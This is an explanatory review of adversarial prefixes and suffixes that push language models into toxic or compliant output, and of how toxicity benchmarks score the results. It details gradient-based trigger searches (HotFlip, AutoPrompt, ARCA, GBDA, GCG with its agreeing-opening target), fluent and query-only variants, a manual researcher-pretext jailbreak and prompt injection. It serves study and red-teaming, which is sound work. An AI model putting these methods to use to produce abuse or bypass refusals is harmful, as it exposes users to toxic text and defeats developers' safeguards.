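# Adversarial prefixes that trigger toxic text in language models, and their use in toxicity evaluation

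## What is an adversarial prefix, and how is toxic output measured?

An adversarial prefix is text placed before a language model's input to make a particular bad output more likely. Here, that output is toxic text: insults, threats, hateful remarks and, by some definitions, sexually explicit writing. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gave an early example, a short string that led OpenAI's GPT-2 to write racist text even when the user's own words were harmless. Attackers can use such strings. People who test models can use them too, because a model that behaves well on everyday input may behave very differently on carefully chosen input. The measured difference depends a good deal on how the tester defines toxicity and how many times the model gets to answer.

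### How earlier text changes later text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software that runs the model picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole continuation y, with tokens y₁ to yₘ, after an input x is therefore a product:

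p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the input x. Adding a prefix a before x replaces x with "a followed by x" in every factor, so each factor can change without any change to the model.

An adversarial prefix makes an otherwise improbable toxic continuation probable. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect with the word "Barack". A model follows it with "Obama" in almost any context, but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", the model will probably produce a closing bracket instead.

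The simplest way to make a language model produce toxic text is to give it a toxic prompt. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that two models that handle both images and text produced harmful continuations more often as the toxicity of the opening rose, even without an attack. *GLaM* (2021) likewise reports that the toxicity of the GLaM language model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. An adversarial prefix need not be offensive itself, so finding one usually takes a search.

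How easily a prefix triggers toxic text also depends on how the model was trained. A base model, such as GPT-2, has learned only to predict text, much of it from the web, so it reproduces the abuse found there and continues toxic text as it would any other text. Developers turn a base model into an aligned model by training it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on tasks written as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train it to produce outputs that human raters prefer. This further training makes toxic text less probable, so an attacker has to raise its probability again.

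### Three things that go by the name "prefix"

A chatbot's input has a fixed layout: the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and a marker after which the model begins its answer. Carlini and colleagues point out that users can write anything in their own messages but cannot change the markers or the text before their messages.

An adversarial prefix is extra text placed directly before the question in a user's message. For example, if a recipe site's chatbot has the system prompt "You are a cooking assistant" and a user asks how to poach an egg, the prefix goes between the system prompt and the question. The same kind of text after the question is an adversarial suffix, and much of the research concerns suffixes. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports experiments that optimise the same sort of string for either position.

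The system prompt also comes before the user's request, so some writers treat a hostile system prompt as a prefix. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, list the system prompt among a system's configuration settings, along with the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). On that view, changing the system prompt changes the system being tested. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, used the system prompt to assign ChatGPT the roles of characters from films and television. Toxic replies in such a test show what an operator can make a model write, but not whether a user who controls only the request could do the same.

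The most confusing use of "prefix" is for the start of the model's reply. Many attackers choose the first few words they want the reply to contain and then search for input that produces them, because a reply that starts harmfully tends to continue that way. Carlini and colleagues call those opening words a "harmful prefix", and *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses "adversarial prefix" for "the forced start of an LLM response". Calling these words the *target opening* avoids confusion with an adversarial prefix, which is part of the input.

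### Nonsense, fluent text and plain instructions

Adversarial prefixes also differ in readability. Programs that search directly over tokens tend to produce strings that no person would write. These strings are conspicuous because they have high perplexity, meaning that they are improbable under a language model. Other programs search among readable sentences. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) starts from ordinary prompts and evolves them by swapping words, paraphrasing, or translating them into another language and back, using a moderation classifier to score the results. It evolves whole prompts, which are closely related to prefixes. People can also write attacks without a program. Carlini and colleagues recall early users who told ChatGPT that they were researchers studying the harms of language models and asked it for examples of what a model should not say.

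A string of any of these kinds may work on one input or on many. An input-specific trigger has to succeed only with the text on which the attacker found it. A universal trigger should work in front of anything. Wallace and colleagues write the search for one as a minimisation:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L(ỹ, f(a; t)) ], with t drawn from a set of inputs

Here f is the model, t is an input, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and L is a loss that falls as that output becomes more likely. E is an average over the inputs. An input-specific search differs only in using a single t instead of this average.

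A universal trigger is meant to work on every input, but it may not work on all of them. In one of their tests on a sentiment classifier, putting three unrelated words in front of positive film reviews cut its accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A universal trigger is still more worrying for a developer than one made for a single input, because whoever finds it can pass it on to people who have no technical skill and no access to the model's internals.

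### Who supplies the prefix

Carlini and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. A malicious user wants the bad output and types the adversarial text into the chatbot, with no need to hide anything. A malicious third party plants text where a model will read it on someone else's behalf, for example in an email that a virtual assistant processes. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In this case, an honest user may receive abuse without having asked for it, and the attacker may face tighter limits on what the planted text can look like.

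Their own work mostly takes the position of a tester, who wants to know the worst a model can do whether or not any attacker would provoke it. They compare this with testing a self-driving car in the most hostile conditions imaginable, even if nobody is trying to make it crash. A tester can allow strings that no user would type. Most of the toxicity research takes this position, including *ToxSearch* and *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), which presents a search tool called EvoTox and compares it with rival methods on an equal budget.

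The searcher's access to the model matters as much as who the searcher is. A searcher with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would change the output. A searcher with black-box access can only send text and read the replies.

### Toxicity as a score

A test of this kind can produce millions of continuations, too many for people to read, so researchers use a classifier to judge whether the text is toxic. They have usually chosen Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe it as the de facto standard and count 61 papers that use it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw will run the service until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

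Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes the sexual attribute as references to sexual acts, body parts or other lewd content. Because the scores are separate, a good-natured erotic passage could in principle score high as sexually explicit and low as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues observe that later research tends to keep only the toxicity score. Such research does not directly measure explicit output, so its results provide little evidence about it.

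Each score lies between 0 and 1. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, and label texts scoring 0.5 or higher as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic, unlike any real collection. A score therefore reflects the classifier's confidence under the assumption of that mixture. Scores also don't measure severity, so a text scoring 0.9 is not necessarily more severe than one scoring 0.6. When three of the dataset's creators labelled texts by hand, they agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. Toxicity classifiers also make systematic errors, such as flagging harmless texts that mention a minority identity.

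Carlini and colleagues used a simpler test, counting an output as toxic if it contained a chosen offensive word anywhere. By that rule, an attack succeeded even if the model swore, then said it was joking and offered to help.

### RealToxicityPrompts

To compare models, researchers need a common set of prompts. Gehman and colleagues built theirs from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the pages into sentences, scored each sentence with Perspective API, and drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on). They did this to over-represent toxic text, which is rare online. They then cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored both halves again. This produced 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, averaging just under 12 tokens.

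Half of the sampled sentences were toxic, but only about a fifth of the prompts are, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are the beginnings of sentences that later turned toxic. The prompts are natural text but not a random sample of what people type, so a toxicity rate measured on them probably overstates the rate in everyday use.

In the test, a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. This format suits base models, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it fits chatbots poorly because people give chatbots instructions and seldom ask them to finish half a sentence.

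Gehman and colleagues contrast their prompts with the "nonsensical" triggers of Wallace and colleagues, and their dataset provides a baseline without an attacker. The distinction is not entirely sharp, though, because all five unmodified models produced at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 for 1,225 of the natural prompts. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or an unfinished stock phrase such as "full of".

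### From scores to rates

Gehman and colleagues summarise the 25 scores per prompt in two ways. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher. If two prompts have highest scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is 50%. If the 0.3 rises to 0.49, the expected maximum toxicity rises to about 0.7, but the toxicity probability stays at 50%.

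On non-toxic prompts GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%; on toxic prompts the figures were 0.75 and 88%. It would be easy to read the 48% as "GPT-2 writes toxic text half the time". It means nothing of the kind. Suppose that each continuation is toxic with probability 2%, independently of the others. The chance that all 25 are clean is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one toxic text is about 40%. For k continuations with probability p each, the formula is

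P(at least one toxic) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Working backwards from GPT-2's 48% gives a rate of about 2.6% per continuation, if every prompt carries the same risk. But prompts differ in risk, and the same 48% could also arise if about half of them always led to toxic text and the rest never did. The toxicity probability alone cannot distinguish between these two models. Even a low rate per continuation can be harmful, and *GLaM* notes that one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application.

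Two results are comparable only if they use the same number of continuations per prompt. Gehman and colleagues did not keep this number constant when they tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. They drew 25 continuations per prompt from a version of GPT-2 with further training on clean text, but only 10 with PPLM, which steers the model with a classifier while it writes, because it was so slow. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, 17%, compared with 23% for the model with further training. With 25 continuations, PPLM's figure could have been as high as 37%, so it is unclear which of the two methods has the lower toxicity probability.

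Research on attacks usually reports an *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs on which the attack produces the bad output. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a common version as the fraction of inputs for which any of up to K responses passes a judge, the person or program that decides what counts as success. Toxicity probability has this form, with K = 25, a judge that accepts any score of 0.5 or higher, and no attacker. The choice of K can decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from 2023. The success rate was 0% with one response per request, but with 100 responses each it was 50% according to a judge model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. This experiment measured compliance with harmful requests rather than toxicity, but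 a larger K can raise toxicity probability in the same way.

Chouldechova and colleagues add that a success rate only estimates an underlying probability, which depends on the judge, the range of inputs and what the attacker is allowed to do. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things. For example, Wallace and colleagues counted an attack on a question-answering model as successful only if the model's answer matched the target word for word, a far stricter rule than a toxicity threshold.

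Expected maximum toxicity uses the highest toxicity score among 25 outputs sampled for each prompt on a fixed list, so it does not measure the worst case over all possible prompts. *Typical-case toxicity* is the rate of toxic output over ordinary prompts. In a set of 52,002 prompts with GPT-4's replies, Zhang and colleagues found 13 replies with a toxicity score above 0.5. *Worst-case toxicity* is the highest rate that any allowed prompt can produce. Nobody can try every prompt, so a search for adversarial prefixes gives only a lower bound, which may be far below the true rate. Carlini and colleagues used brute-force search to prove that some inputs make GPT-2 produce certain rare, harmless tokens, then tested whether two attack programs could find such inputs. The better program found one in 11% of the cases.

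## How is a toxic prefix found when the model's internals are open?

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257⁶ possible six-token prefixes, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need roughly 500 billion years to try them all. An attacker with white-box access can try far fewer, because the gradient gives a rough estimate of which tokens are worth trying. Wallace and colleagues based their search for universal triggers on these estimates, and several later methods modify that search.

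### Estimating the effect of a new token

A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that act as coordinates. The attacker runs the model on a text, which is called a forward pass, and calculates the loss from the result. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each coordinate moved slightly.

Someone attacking an image classifier can use the gradient directly to adjust every pixel slightly. Text doesn't allow this because tokens are discrete, as Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. A slightly shifted embedding almost never matches an actual token, so it can't be entered as text.

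Wallace and colleagues adapted their solution from HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 for attacking text classifiers. It estimates what would happen if the embedding jumped all the way to that of another token:

L(new) ≈ L(old) + (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

Here e_old is the embedding of the current token, e_new is the embedding of the candidate, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current token. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The formula assumes the loss changes at a constant rate, so the estimated change is the distance moved times the slope in that direction. Scoring the whole vocabulary for one position takes one such product per token, which Wallace and colleagues report takes less computation than a single forward pass.

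A toy example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates. The current token, A, is at (1, 1), the loss is 2.0 and the gradient is (−0.2, 0.1). Token B is at (3, −1), so a swap from A to B moves the coordinates by (2, −2). The estimated change in loss is 2 × (−0.2) + (−2) × 0.1 = −0.6, which gives a predicted loss of 1.4. The same calculation for token C, at (2, 1), gives a predicted loss of 1.8, so B looks much better. But when the attacker puts each token into the prefix and runs the model, the loss is 1.9 with B and 1.7 with C, so C is the better choice.

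The slope at A describes the loss well only near A, and B is almost three times as far from A as C is. Every real token swap is a jump of this kind, so the attacker uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then runs forward passes to choose the best one. Checking every possible single-token swap in a six-token prefix would take 301,542 loss calculations, but a shortlist of 100 tokens per position reduces that to 600.

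### The search, step by step

The search for the trigger with the lowest average loss goes as follows.

1. Choose a length. Longer triggers work better and shorter ones are easier to hide. In the attack on a sentiment classifier, one added word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.
2. Fill the trigger with copies of a common word or letter. For GPT-2 the starting string was the letter "a" six times.
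3. Put the trigger in front of a batch of inputs, calculate the average loss, and take the average gradient for each trigger position.
4. At each position, use the estimate above to rank the whole vocabulary, and keep the k most promising tokens.
5. Work through the positions from left to right, trying the shortlisted tokens and measuring the real loss on the batch.
6. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

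Step 5 uses a *beam search*, which keeps several partly updated triggers instead of just one. With a beam size of 5 and k = 20, the program tries 20 candidates on each of five triggers, measures the loss of all 100 results, and keeps the best five. This helps when the token that looks best at the first position leaves no good choices for the second. Beam search helped a lot in attacks on question-answering models but hardly at all on classifiers. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues used 100 candidates and a beam size of 1, so the program kept only the best trigger at each position. They had limited computing power and suspected that larger settings would have produced stronger triggers.

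The starting string seems to matter little. Starting from the token nearest the average of all embeddings, or restarting several times from random tokens, led to similar final losses, which the researchers took as a sign that many effective triggers exist. They also tried taking a small step along the gradient and then moving to the nearest real token, which is closer to the image method, but this was slower to converge on a good trigger.

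Many of GPT-2's tokens are parts of words, so when the program swaps one token in the trigger, the resulting text may split into tokens differently. The program therefore converts the trigger back to text after each swap and tokenizes it again. This rarely caused trouble with triggers of three to six tokens.

### A loss for toxic text

The same search can attack a classifier or a text generator, and only the loss has to change. A classifier has a fixed set of labels, so the attacker can simply choose the wrong one. With a generator there is no single right target. GPT-2 tends to continue whatever the user wrote in a grammatical way, so no trigger could make it produce one particular sentence after every input. Wallace and colleagues settled for output that resembled a set of target statements. For each target y, with tokens y₁ to yₘ, they added up

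log(1 − p(y₁)) + log(1 − p(y₂)) + … + log(1 − p(yₘ))

where each p is the probability of that token given the trigger, the user's input and the earlier tokens of the target. They then averaged the sum over targets and inputs, and searched for the trigger that made it as low as possible.

Minimising this loss makes the target tokens more probable, because log(1 − p) falls as p rises. It is about −0.01 when p is 0.01, −0.69 when p is 0.5, and −2.3 when p is 0.9, and it falls without limit as p approaches 1.

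Later attacks mostly use −log p instead of Wallace and colleagues' log(1 − p). Both losses fall as p rises, but they reward different improvements. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers −log p by 2.3 but log(1 − p) by only 0.009. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers −log p by only 0.1 but log(1 − p) by 2.3. An attacker who needs an exact sentence should therefore prefer −log p, since one very improbable token is enough to keep the sentence from appearing. Wallace and colleagues' loss gives such tokens little weight and mainly rewards the parts of the targets that the model can easily produce, which may suit an attacker who wants hateful text but doesn't care about the wording.

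They first used racist tweets as targets and non-racist tweets as stand-ins for users' inputs. Later they found that about thirty racist statements, written by hand and averaging ten tokens, worked about as well. They could also leave out the user inputs, so a trigger can work in front of varied inputs even if the search doesn't average over them.

### What the trigger did to GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues ran the search on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It returned six tokens that make no sense together, ending with the name of a racial group. They generated 100 texts from this trigger alone, sampling each token from the model's ten most probable, and labelled the results by hand. They judged 98% to be about race, offensive, or both, and 63% to be explicitly racist.

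Web text about racial groups contains plenty of abuse, so the researchers checked whether the group name alone would trigger racist text. When they prompted GPT-2 with only the name, 2% of 100 texts were explicitly racist, compared with 63% for the full prefix. With 100 texts, chance could move the 63% by about ten points either way, so it cannot explain the difference. They also report that the model still wrote extremely offensive text when they replaced the name with that of another group. The other five tokens evidently made a large difference. Putting five random tokens before the name would have been a stricter control, because GPT-2 might respond to any nonsense with less ordinary text.

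Even so, the trigger was less innocuous than a random string because it referred to race. The 98% figure counts any text about race, hostile or not, so the 63% figure is the better measure of toxicity.

That figure depends on the researchers' own judgement, which they describe as highly subjective. One published sample labelled "racist" is mostly a rambling imitation of a news report about a politician's remarks on Black voters, and another reader might have labelled it differently. The detailed breakdown also adds up to 110%: 63% racist, 20% about race but not offensive, 25% offensive but not about race, and 2% neither. If the two headline figures are right, the middle categories should total 35%, not 45%.

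The 100 texts also contained no user input. Only a handful of published samples show the trigger working in front of a user's own words, so the success rate for that case is unknown. Still, 63% is a rate per text, not a rate for the worst of many attempts. GPT-2's rate on the non-toxic web prompts of Gehman and colleagues was only about 2.6% per text, assuming all prompts were equally risky. The two studies judged toxicity differently, so the ratio between the rates means little, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The trigger also worked on the next larger GPT-2, although it hadn't been optimised for that model.

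### Flat-Earth triggers

A single trigger does not show how often the search succeeds. Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, repeated the search with the same settings on four other topics: the shape of the Earth, the safety of vaccines, human-caused climate change, and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For each topic, they wrote one set of target statements supporting a claim, one opposing it, and one mixing the two. They made 50 triggers from each set and generated 20 texts from each trigger. They published examples only for the flat-Earth topic, the least likely of the four to cause harm.

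The table shows the share of texts on the intended topic, averaged over the 50 triggers, with the best trigger's share in brackets.

| Claim | Supporting targets | Mixed targets | Opposing targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | 17% (75%) | 19% (70%) | 6% (55%) |
| Vaccines are safe | 88% (100%) | 83% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| PizzaGate is real | 17% (50%) | 50% (95%) | 39% (90%) |
| Human-caused climate change is real | 85% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 73% (100%) |

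Almost any run of the search produced a usable trigger on broad topics, while most triggers failed on narrow ones. But an attacker needs only one that works and can keep searching. The bracketed figures are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best of 50 results, and each result is based on only 20 texts. If all the triggers in the first cell had the same 17% success rate, the best would usually score 35% or 40% by chance. The best flat-Earth trigger reached 75%, so it was almost certainly better than the rest, though it might have scored lower on new texts.

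Steering the model's opinion was much harder than choosing its subject. Climate triggers tended to produce text that accepted human-caused climate change even when the targets denied it, and the best trigger for producing such text came from a search for triggers that would produce denial. Vaccine triggers tended to produce anti-vaccine text whatever the targets were. The targets had more influence over opinion on the flat Earth and PizzaGate, but Heidenreich and Williams had few on-topic texts for those subjects.

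The racist trigger for GPT-2 may have worked similarly, by moving the model to a subject and style of writing in which abuse is common. If so, the search should work best where the training text is already hostile. The flat-Earth triggers are slight evidence of this. Their most frequent pieces included meaningless fragments such as "fff", but also "Illuminati", a name associated with conspiracy theories in general more than with the shape of the Earth.

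### Searching for the prompt and the output together

Wallace and colleagues had to write down examples of what they wanted GPT-2 to say. A tester may not know in advance which toxic statements a model is prone to make. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore let the program search for a prompt x and an output o at the same time. Their method, ARCA, looks for the pair that maximises

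φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The score φ describes the behaviour the tester is looking for, such as a harmless prompt about a celebrity followed by a toxic output. The second part is high when the model is likely to write the output o after the prompt x, and λ sets its weight. ARCA changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output. It stops when φ is high enough and the model produces o from x by taking the most probable token at every step, or when it runs out of attempts. Because the output is not randomly sampled, success does not depend on chance.

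ARCA also shortlists tokens with a gradient estimate and then checks them exactly. Instead of using the slope at the current token, as HotFlip does, it averages the slopes at several randomly chosen tokens. Jones and colleagues expected this to estimate the loss better across the whole vocabulary. In the toy example, ARCA would rely less on the slope at A to estimate the loss at B.

Output tokens need a further correction. For example, no later token depends on the last output token, so its embedding does not affect the probability of any other token, and the gradient of log p with respect to that embedding is zero. The gradient therefore cannot show which token is likely there. But an ordinary forward pass already gives the exact probability of every token in that position, so ARCA adds this probability to its estimate.

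Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and GBDA on a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020, builds on the Wallace search. It uses the slope at the current token to shortlist tokens for one position, then checks them exactly. GBDA works with blends of tokens.

In one experiment, the researchers fixed the output and searched only for a prompt. They collected comments on online articles that at least half of the human raters had found toxic: 68 of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. Each method had to find a prompt of two to eight tokens that made the model produce a given comment exactly. For three-token comments, every method failed more than half the time. Some of these comments may be impossible to produce, so the researchers also calculated success rates using only those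 for which at least one run of any method had found a prompt. On GPT-2, ARCA then succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. Since the output was fixed, ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt came from averaging the gradients.

A prompt counted here only if it led to one exact comment, while Wallace and colleagues accepted any racist text. The low rates for three-token comments therefore don't show that GPT-2 rarely produces toxic text under attack.

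In another experiment, the program searched for both the prompt and the output. Every prompt token had to have a toxicity probability below 0.01, and at least one output token had to have one above 0.5. ARCA reliably found such pairs, while AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues attribute this difference to ARCA's correction for output tokens. When the search also favoured natural wording, ARCA found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities.

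When the researchers used a neural toxicity classifier in φ, the program found text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. They switched to a cruder score that adds up the toxicity of individual words. This score is harder to fool, but it ignores how words combine, so a prompt can pass as clean because each of its words is harmless, even if together they make it obvious what comes next. One of the published prompts names a politician and stops just before "sex offender", after words that lead naturally to that phrase. Such a case is weaker evidence of hidden toxicity than "surprise", the researchers' word for this task, might suggest. It resembles the unfinished stock phrases among the natural prompts of Gehman and colleagues.

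ARCA produces whole prompts, each matched to one output. These prompts can help find failures before a model is released, but they are not universal triggers, and the search does not optimize them to work in front of other text.

### Blending tokens

Guo and colleagues designed GBDA to make classifiers mislabel text, not to produce toxic output. It avoids jumping between tokens for most of the search. It keeps a table with a row for each position and a column for each token, and uses it to calculate the probability of each token at each position. The model receives a blend of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. In the earlier toy example, a position that is half B and half C would have the embedding (2.5, 0), which belongs to no token.

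The probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient as with an image. At each step, GBDA adds random noise to the table and converts it into probabilities with the Gumbel-softmax formula. A temperature setting controls how blended the result is. Near zero, almost all the weight falls on one token, as in real text. The loss can also penalize improbable wording and straying from the original text's meaning. At the end, the program draws real tokens from the table and tests them, repeating until one text fools the classifier or the program reaches a limit on attempts.

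This worked very well on classifiers, cutting the accuracy of BERT, a language model adapted to sort news articles by topic, from 95.1% to 2.5%. Yet Jones and colleagues found that on GPT-2 it produced the intended three-token toxic comment in fewer than 1% of attempts, probably because real tokens are a poor substitute for the blend that the program has optimised. Guo and colleagues accept that some draws will fail even after the optimisation succeeds. A rough match is often good enough in their task, where any wrong label counts as success, but a prompt that must produce three exact tokens leaves much less room for error.

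### From toxic words to an agreeing opening

Earlier searches often failed against aligned models, which have learned to refuse requests for abusive text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose a different target and widened the search at each step. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), has since become a common white-box test. They used it to find adversarial suffixes and measured whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether the output was toxic.

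GCG's target is an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by what the user asked for. The loss is −log p of this opening and doesn't cover the rest of the reply. Zou and colleagues decided against targeting a full harmful answer for two reasons. A request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker writes may be improbable under the model even when another is not. A written answer also fits only one request, so it can't be used to find a universal suffix. An agreeing opening can be adapted to any request, and a model that starts its reply this way will usually go on to answer.

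The opening repeats the request so that the suffix can't simply replace it. If the target were only the word "Sure", the program might find a suffix meaning "never mind, tell me a joke". The model would answer "Sure" and tell a joke, and the attack would fail.

GCG's search closely resembles AutoPrompt's. At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position and tests replacements only there. GCG shortlists the k most promising tokens for every position in the suffix, randomly samples swaps from these lists, measures the actual loss for each, and makes the best swap. Both methods can use the same number of forward passes per step, but GCG avoids spending a whole step on a position where no replacement helps much. To make a suffix universal, GCG starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones, summing the gradients over requests.

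Zou and colleagues compared the methods on Vicuna, an openly available chat model, by testing whether each could make the model produce specific harmful strings. GCG succeeded with 88% of the 100 strings, and AutoPrompt, whose algorithm is only slightly different, with 25%. GBDA and PEZ, which both rely on continuous optimisation, never succeeded. In a separate test, GCG got Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests.

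GCG can optimise a prefix as well as a suffix, but its target is an opening that agrees to the user's request. The GPT-2 trigger produced hostile text on its own, whereas a GCG prefix only makes agreement more likely, so any toxicity has to come from the request. With such a prefix, a model asked how to poach an egg should just explain how. A high GCG success rate therefore shows that a model's refusals are weak, but it is little evidence of whether the model would abuse a user who hadn't asked for toxic text.

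### Putting a toxicity classifier in the loop

An attacker can also use toxicity itself as the loss. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) pass the model's reply to a safety classifier, then run the gradient back through the classifier and the language model to update only the prompt. The method needs no target statements, because any reply the classifier labels unsafe counts. Wichers et al. report that it found more effective prompts than a strong reinforcement learning method, and that it still worked after further training had made the model's replies safer. One variant penalizes unrealistic prompts, and another trains a separate language model to write the prompts.

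Like ARCA, this method finds whole prompts. Because the program can follow the classifier's gradient, it may learn to exploit the classifier's errors, the same problem that made Jones and colleagues give up on neural classifiers. A second classifier or a human reader not involved in the search would measure success more reliably.

More recent gradient searches have mostly aimed at compliance. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) traces GCG back through AutoPrompt to HotFlip, and describes jailbreaking as the typical goal of such optimisation. Even a study of toxicity, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), used GCG to test how often its models completed harmful requests. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* comes closer to the original idea by starting from harmless text, but its text-only version still optimises a suffix to make the model answer "Sure" to 71 phrases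 such as "Humans need clean air".

The clearest recent use of a toxicity gradient is a defence. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) estimates how the toxicity of a model's output changes with the prompt's embeddings, then adjusts the embeddings until the toxicity score falls below 0.5. Moving them in the opposite direction should raise toxicity, but it would produce altered embeddings rather than a string of tokens. Someone running the model could feed these in directly, but a chatbot user could not type them.

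Other work tries to reduce the computation the search needs. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a gradient predicted from the model's intermediate calculations. The method still picks each token by measuring the real loss, as Wallace and colleagues did in 2019. The tests again used harmful requests, so it is still unknown whether predicted gradients would also find toxic triggers.

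## How are toxic prefixes found by queries alone, and made to read like ordinary text?

Hardly anyone would type the six-token GPT-2 trigger unless someone had given it to them, so its 63% rate of racist output is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users see such text. Nonsense triggers are also easy to detect, because a chatbot's operator can measure the perplexity of every message and reject the most improbable ones. Voice assistants are even less exposed, because their speech recognition software turns sounds into ordinary words.

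Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, measured how conspicuous these strings are. GPT-2's average perplexity on ordinary chatbot conversations was about 39, meaning that it was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among 39 equally likely ones. Triggers from the Wallace search averaged about 10 million. Guessing blindly from GPT-2's whole vocabulary would give a perplexity of only 50,257, so GPT-2 gave these tokens far less probability than chance would. A few extreme strings can dominate such an average, but even a crude filter would catch most text of this kind.

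The gradient search also needs the model's weights, which ChatGPT users do not have. A tester may therefore want a method that needs only queries, one that produces readable text, or both. Several published methods offer only one of the two, and most of them find a whole prompt rather than a prefix that works in front of other text.

### Adding fluency to the trigger search

Mehrabi and colleagues first changed the objective of the Wallace search. Their version, UAT-LM, still finds a six-token prefix a, but it also rewards the prefix for being probable text. It maximises

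Σ over targets y of [ log p(y | a) + log p(a) ]

The first term is high when the prefix makes a toxic target y likely, and the second is high when the prefix itself is likely under the language model. Their sum is the log probability that the model would write the prefix and then the target without a prompt.

Suppose that prefix A has a probability of 10⁻¹² and gives the target a probability of 10⁻³, while prefix B has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and gives the target 10⁻⁵. A is 100 times better at triggering the target, but the combined probability is 10⁻¹⁵ for A and 10⁻¹³ for B, so the search ranks B higher. The objective gives higher scores to text that tends to occur with abuse, which may be why UAT-LM's triggers were more toxic than those of the original search.

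The average perplexity fell to about 10,000, a thousand times lower than before but still more than 200 times higher than in ordinary conversation. The new term also doesn't account for the preceding conversation, so even a fairly fluent trigger can be an odd thing to say next.

To fix this, the researchers' second method, UTSC, uses the gradient search to find single trigger words instead of a six-token prefix. The program gives one of these words and the conversation so far to DialoGPT, a small conversational model, which writes ten complete candidate messages. The program then scores them with three toxicity classifiers and sends one. The most successful variant, UTSC-1, sends the most toxic candidate. Its messages had an average perplexity of about 160.

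They tested the attacks in 100 conversations between two copies of DialoGPT, one acting as the attacker and the other as the target. Half began with a neutral topic and half with a sentence from Reddit, and the attack came on the third turn. Three crowdworkers then judged each conversation. They found about 20% of the replies toxic, whether the attack was the original trigger, UAT-LM or UTSC-1, and they rated UTSC-1 best for fluency, relevance and coherence.

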